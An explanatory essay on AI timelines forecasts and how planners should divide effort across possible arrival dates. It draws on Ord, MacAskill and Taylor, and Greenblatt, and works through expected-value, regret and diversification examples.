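A planner who leaves a question for later is guessing how much time remains. Estimates of when AI will have transformative effects, called *timelines*, differ by decades, and a project that suits an early arrival may be of little use if AI arrives late. Planners therefore have to divide their effort among possible dates without knowing which is right.

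### Forecasts of different events

Forecasters often give different dates because they are predicting different things. Daniel Kokotajlo forecasts several milestones, including the "Automated Coder", which exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for it (the date he thinks is as likely to be too early as too late) moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. The project's next update shortened its forecasts slightly again.

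In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 Forethought essay, Toby Ord forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose this event because plans that mature after it are likely to be disrupted.

The table also includes two groups of forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* in June 2026, and the Metaculus figures come from the forecasting site's question list in July.

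| Forecaster | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | mid-2028 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Ord | AI that could take over and doubles the rate of progress | 2038 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

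The forecasts differ partly because they define the event differently. Kokotajlo's two dates are about two years apart, and the two on Metaculus about four. But Kokotajlo's 2030 and the institute's 2050 are for events that sound about equally demanding, so most of that 20-year gap is probably real disagreement.

### The case for broad timelines

Ord thinks most people should have *broad* timelines, with probability spread over many years, rather than short or long ones. He gives an 80% chance that transformative AI will arrive between three and 100 years from now, a 10% chance that it will arrive sooner, and a 10% chance that it will arrive later.

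His first reason is that well-informed people keep disagreeing. When two equally informed people disagree, each is closer to the truth about half the time, yet anyone confident of a narrow range of dates has to believe that hardly any of their equally informed opponents are closer than they are. AI researchers, economists and psychologists also know different things that bear on the question, and no one person can judge all of them.

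His second reason is that careful forecasters are themselves very uncertain. In the distribution Ord cites, Kokotajlo, a leading figure among people with short timelines, gave 2028 as the most likely year for AI that matches top experts. But he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. By the time of 80,000 Hours' August 2026 interview with Ord, *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, the interval had narrowed but still ran from nine months to 14 years.

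The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suspects that forecasters who model fast scenarios in detail give the slow ones much less thought. He also points out that a late date might reflect a destructive war between the United States and China rather than technical difficulty. Ord replies that planners usually need to know when the AI will exist, not when it could have existed. If governments delay it until 2040, alignment researchers still get the extra years. This answers the second worry well but not the first, because slow projects depend on the late part of the distribution, which forecasters may have considered least.

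A single date leaves out most of this uncertainty. Ord calculates that Kokotajlo's distribution gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. Someone who prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

Officials could misuse the uncertainty by assuming whichever date suits them, or by waiting for experts to agree. Ord compares them to the mayor of a town beside a volcano, where some experts think it could erupt within a year and others expect at least ten years. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the first group is right, and should start building earthworks to divert the lava in case the second is. Waiting for agreement is dangerous because the evidence about AI will probably stay inconclusive until only a hurried response is possible.

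### What a late arrival leaves time for

If transformative AI arrives in 2028, governments, companies and technology will probably be much the same as today. By 2035, the leading companies could be different, perhaps because an investment bubble burst. Export controls might have pushed China into building a strong chip industry, and high unemployment might have made restrictions on AI popular.

Ord therefore recommends being more open to plans that would fail in today's world and less attached to plans that depend on its details. He also warns against compromising one's values to please the current leaders of companies and governments. People who worry about AI risk should avoid claims that would discredit them if years passed without a transformation.

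If transformative AI arrives late, there is also time for slow projects such as founding a research field, training students or rising through a government department. Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate much of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. AI governance was hardly a field ten years ago, and governments now seek out its researchers. These examples show how much slow projects can achieve, but Ord chose them because they succeeded. Many new organisations and fields never grow, so the average slow project achieves less.

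To estimate how much the risk of an early arrival reduces the value of slow work, Ord considers writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20%, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. More generally, if there is a probability *q* that AI arrives before a project pays off, and the project is then worthless, it must be at least

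$$\frac{1}{1-q}$$

times as good as a project that is sure to pay off in time. With *q* at 20%, it must be 1.25 times as good. With *q* at 50%, it must be twice as good. Ord's median of 2038 implies that a project taking 12 years loses half its value. He thinks slow projects with ten times the impact of the quick alternatives are not that uncommon, and they would easily survive either reduction.

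But Ord accepts that there is another reason to prefer quick projects besides the risk of being too late, which is that AI safety and governance are more neglected now than they will be later. If that made quick work three times as valuable, a slow project with a 20% risk of being too late would have to look 3.75 times as good as a quick one before allowing for timing, rather than 1.25 times. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it is still the best about half the time once they account for timelines.

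### Where effort has most influence

In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), MacAskill and Mia Taylor compare the *leverage* of different timelines, meaning the expected impact of a strategy if a particular timeline is correct. They leave aside the separate question of how likely each timeline is.

They imagine that AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, a current American laboratory is almost certainly the first to automate it, capabilities then rise very fast, and governments have done little to prepare. In the 2035 scenario, institutions have had years to get used to AI, although China may be ahead. In the 2045 scenario, the United States and China are about equally likely to lead, and progress after automation is probably slower.

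Their measure of leverage uses the same two quantities as MacAskill's formula for survival and flourishing:

- The impact of work against AI takeover is the reduction in takeover risk, multiplied by the value of the future if there is no takeover.
- The impact of work to improve that future is the increase in its value, multiplied by the probability that there is no takeover.

Preventing a takeover does less good if the surviving society is likely to fail in some other way. People who argue for concentrating on short timelines often overlook this and consider only how much they can reduce the risk of takeover. MacAskill and Taylor each estimated the chances of avoiding four such failures. The table gives Taylor's figures first, and every probability assumes that there is no takeover and the conditions above it hold.

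| Condition | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group controls nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other major catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Reflection and bargaining go well | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Product | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.042 |

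The middle date does best in both sets of estimates. A 2027 arrival brings a greater risk that a few people seize power during a rapid takeoff, and a 2045 arrival makes it more likely that authoritarian governments will control much of the future. (MacAskill and Taylor print 0.14 for Taylor's 2045 product, but her four figures multiply to about 0.16. This reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to about 75% without changing the order.)

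Preventing a takeover is therefore worth 29% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 scenario by Taylor's estimates, and 54% more by MacAskill's. Someone has more leverage in the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce takeover risk by more than that percentage more than in the 2035 scenario. For example, by MacAskill's figures, a researcher who could cut the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to cut it by more than 1.54 points in the 2027 scenario to have more leverage there.

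MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet this condition. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before there are enough trained people and good projects. If progress is slower, funders may also have a period when they can pay for many human-level AI researchers that remain under control.

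Funders who invest in the leading AI companies could have the most money in the scenario where it is hardest to spend. Those investments do best if the companies reach transformative AI early, and may collapse if there is a long slump first.

For work on improving the future if takeover is avoided, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively favour focusing on arrival dates around 2045. Takeover is less likely if society has had longer to prepare, so the improvements are more likely to matter. They are unsure whether the improvements would be easier to make. People concerned about AI would have more knowledge and money by then, but probably less influence over whoever was building it.

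They call the paper a rough research note and warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. The ranking of dates is therefore weak evidence. Their general point does not depend on the ranking, because anyone who works to prevent a disaster has to consider what the disaster would destroy.

Leverage alone also doesn't determine which date to prepare for. If the researcher could cut the risk by 1.5 points in 2027 or by one point in 2035, the gains would be about 0.32 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035 by Taylor's estimates. The 2027 scenario has slightly more leverage, but someone who thought 2035 was twice as likely should still prepare for 2035 if they had to choose.

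### The case for concentrating on an early arrival

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied to Ord that most people should focus on short timelines, and 80,000 Hours raised this reply with Ord in the interview. Greenblatt gives about a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. If transformative AI arrived immediately after that automation, Ord's five-year book would lose half its value instead of a fifth.

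Greenblatt also thinks that effort achieves more in scenarios where AI arrives early, because they are more neglected. MacAskill and Taylor report that the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, its resources in 2035 would be about two to six times what they were in 2027, so each person's work would be a much smaller share of the total. But this growth depends on people recruiting and training others today, which helps mainly if AI arrives late.

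Scenarios in which transformative AI arrives early are also more dangerous, so there is more risk to remove. This gives people trying to prevent a takeover a strong reason to concentrate on early scenarios, though MacAskill and Taylor's estimates suggest that a future saved in those scenarios might be worth somewhat less. People trying to improve the future after a takeover has been avoided have a reason to work on later scenarios instead, because a takeover is less likely to undo their improvements.

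Planning is more concrete if the companies and methods involved already exist. Ord agrees that safety theorists who plan for a distant date may drift into unproductive work. He thinks this argument is weaker for, for example, someone entering government with a 50% chance of holding a senior AI post by 2035, because they would have plenty of definite goals along the way.

Last, Greenblatt argues that work to prepare for transformative AI arriving early usually remains useful if it arrives late. MacAskill and Taylor partly agree, since a research community built in a hurry can move on to other problems. But some work for later scenarios has to start now. Developing a strong AI safety field in China would probably take many years, and a politician who might be influential in 2040 may first need support in running for state office.

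Ord thinks Greenblatt is right about nearly all of this, but that the arguments don't apply to everyone. For instance, he would not want the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio to abandon his search for a fundamentally safer kind of AI. Greenblatt's claim is about most people, so it allows for such exceptions. The remaining disagreement depends partly on how many people have an unusually good option that is slow to pay off.

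### Regret and expected value

People can choose badly even when they have reasonable estimates. Suppose transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving early, 50% in the middle period and 30% late. A quick project, such as testing current models for a particular danger, does the most good if AI arrives early. A slow project, such as building a research institute, achieves nothing if AI arrives early but does more good than the quick project if AI arrives in the middle period or late.

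| Project | Early (20%) | Middle (50%) | Late (30%) | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 6 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Slow | 0 | 4 | 5 | 3.5 | 6 |

The slow project has an expected value of 0 + 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, against 1.2 + 1 + 0.3 = 2.5 for the quick one. A planner who wants to do as much good as possible on average should choose the slow project.

*Regret* is the difference between what a choice achieved and what the best available choice would have achieved. The slow project's largest regret is 6, because if AI arrives early it achieves 0 and the quick project would have achieved 6. The quick project's largest regret is 4, because if AI arrives late it achieves 1 and the slow project would have achieved 5. Minimising the largest possible regret therefore means choosing the quick project, although it is worth less on average.

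Ord suspects that many people who worry about missing their chance reason this way. If he spent three and a half years writing a book and transformative AI arrived while the publisher was typesetting it, he would feel terrible. But he thinks people give too much weight to the chance of feeling like "a chump". If the chance of an early arrival were 1%, the regret would be just as painful to imagine, and the rule would still pick the quick project, even though the slow one would be worth about 4.3 and the quick one 1.7.

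The choice can also depend on an option nobody wants. Suppose the planner learns of a gamble that loses 1 if AI arrives early, gains nothing if it arrives in the middle period and gains 8 if it arrives late. Its expected value is only 2.2, so the planner should ignore it. But it raises the best result available in the late case from 5 to 8, which increases the quick project's largest regret from 4 to 7. The slow project's largest regret is still 6, and the gamble's is 7, so a planner following the rule now chooses the slow project, even though neither project has changed.

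Decision theorists use the regret rule mainly when they have no probabilities. Planners who have rough probabilities can do better by asking how wrong those would have to be to change the decision. If the middle period stays 5/3 times as likely as the late one, the quick project becomes the better choice once the chance of an early arrival exceeds about 31%. Someone with Greenblatt's timelines might reasonably put the chance higher than that, depending on what counts as early, and so choose the quick project without using the regret rule.

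Regret can still count as one of a choice's consequences. A person who would give up altruistic work after a wasted decade should include the loss of that future work when comparing careers. The loss then has a definite size and probability, and other consequences can outweigh it.

### Projects that are good whatever happens

Bostrom's advice to choose robustly positive projects seems to offer a way to plan without knowing when transformative AI will arrive. According to *Superintelligence 29*, he also wants projects to be *elastic*, meaning that extra effort makes a large difference to the result. Training officials might be robustly positive but not very elastic if their governments would have trained them anyway.

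Suppose a third project is worth 3 whenever AI arrives. It never fails, and its largest regret is only 3, but its expected value is half a unit below the slow project's. A planner who trusts all the estimates and still chooses the third project gives up that half unit for certainty. This trade underlies the objection that robustness is mere ambiguity aversion. Another commenter adds that the advice seems to conflict with consequentialism unless it is only a rule of thumb for maximising value.

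The reply is that favouring robust projects corrects for the optimizer's curse, and that the slow project is more likely to be overrated because its figures depend on guesses about politics and technology many years away. If a fair correction would lower the slow project's value by 20% and the steady project's by 5%, they are worth 2.8 and 2.85, which makes the steady project slightly better. A planner who chooses it for this reason is still maximising expected value, but is using better estimates to do so.

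This defence works only if the steady project's estimates are more reliable. A project can look good for every arrival date because all three estimates share the same mistake. For example, if the officials later help their government oppress people with AI, training them could be harmful whether AI arrives early or late.

Broad timelines also don't remove the problem of imprecise probabilities. Ord spreads his probability over many years, but he still gives each period a definite share. Someone who could say only that the chance of an early arrival is between 10% and 40% would value the slow project at between about 2.6 and 3.9. The maximality rule would then not rank it against the steady project. Choosing the steady project in that case just because its value is certain would be ambiguity aversion.

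### When to spread effort

Uncertainty does not by itself justify spreading effort, though people often respond to it by doing a little of everything. In the example, a planner who split their effort equally between the quick project and the slow one would achieve exactly 3 whenever AI arrived, assuming that half the effort produces half the result. That would reduce the largest regret to 3 but lower the expected value from 3.5 to 3.

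One is *diminishing returns*, which is also why Ord's model divided researchers among several topics. Suppose four times the effort only doubles the result, and the figures in the table are for a whole community working on one project. The best division then gives about a third of the effort to the quick project and two-thirds to the slow one, for an expected value of 4.3. An equal split is worth 4.2, so the division only needs to be roughly right.

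An individual should usually consider what others are already doing. If 80% of this community worked on the quick project, a newcomer would do nearly three times as much good by joining the slow one. The newcomer should work on it full-time, because splitting their time according to the community's ideal division would do less to correct the imbalance.

Ord recommends opposite changes to different groups. He wants governments, academics and civil society to do more in case AI arrives early, when the world is least prepared. But he suspects that people already working on AI risk have gone beyond *hedging* and are betting on an early arrival. Hedging means giving early dates somewhat more attention than their probability alone would justify. He isn't certain, because nobody has a full picture of what these people are all working on.

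Differences in skill are another reason for a community to spread its effort across projects while each member specialises in one. Suppose a researcher could achieve 2.5 on the quick project and 1.5 on the slow one, while a civil servant could achieve 0.5 and 3.5. If both divide their time equally between the projects, they achieve 4 in total. If each works only on the project they are better at, they achieve 6, and the community still covers both possibilities.

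Spreading effort is also worthwhile when it helps people learn what works. Suppose one of two proposed institutes would be worth 7 with the full budget and the other nothing, but nobody knows which. Putting the whole budget into either one has an expected value of 3.5. If a trial with a tenth of the budget on each would reveal the good one, the funder should run the trial and then give that institute the remaining 80%, for a total value of 6.3.

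Learning about the date is less likely to help, since Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the events are close. Planners can still make slow projects easier to abandon. If the people building the institute could switch to urgent testing when AI began to arrive early, and so achieve a value of 3 instead of 0, the slow project's expected value would rise from 3.5 to 4.1, which is much better than splitting effort from the start.

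Dividing effort can ruin projects that need a minimum scale. If the institute achieves nothing with half its budget, a planner who splits the money equally gets only half the value of the quick project, or 1.25 on average. The funder should then pay for the institute in full or not at all. Several small grants also offer little protection against uncertainty if every recipient assumes that today's leading companies will build transformative AI.

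A planner who has worked out which probabilities would change the decision can also ignore much of the news about timelines. In the original example, the slow project is still the better choice if a new forecast raises the chance of an early arrival from 20% to 25%. A rise to 40% would be a reason to switch, as long as abandoning the slow project doesn't waste too much of the work already done.
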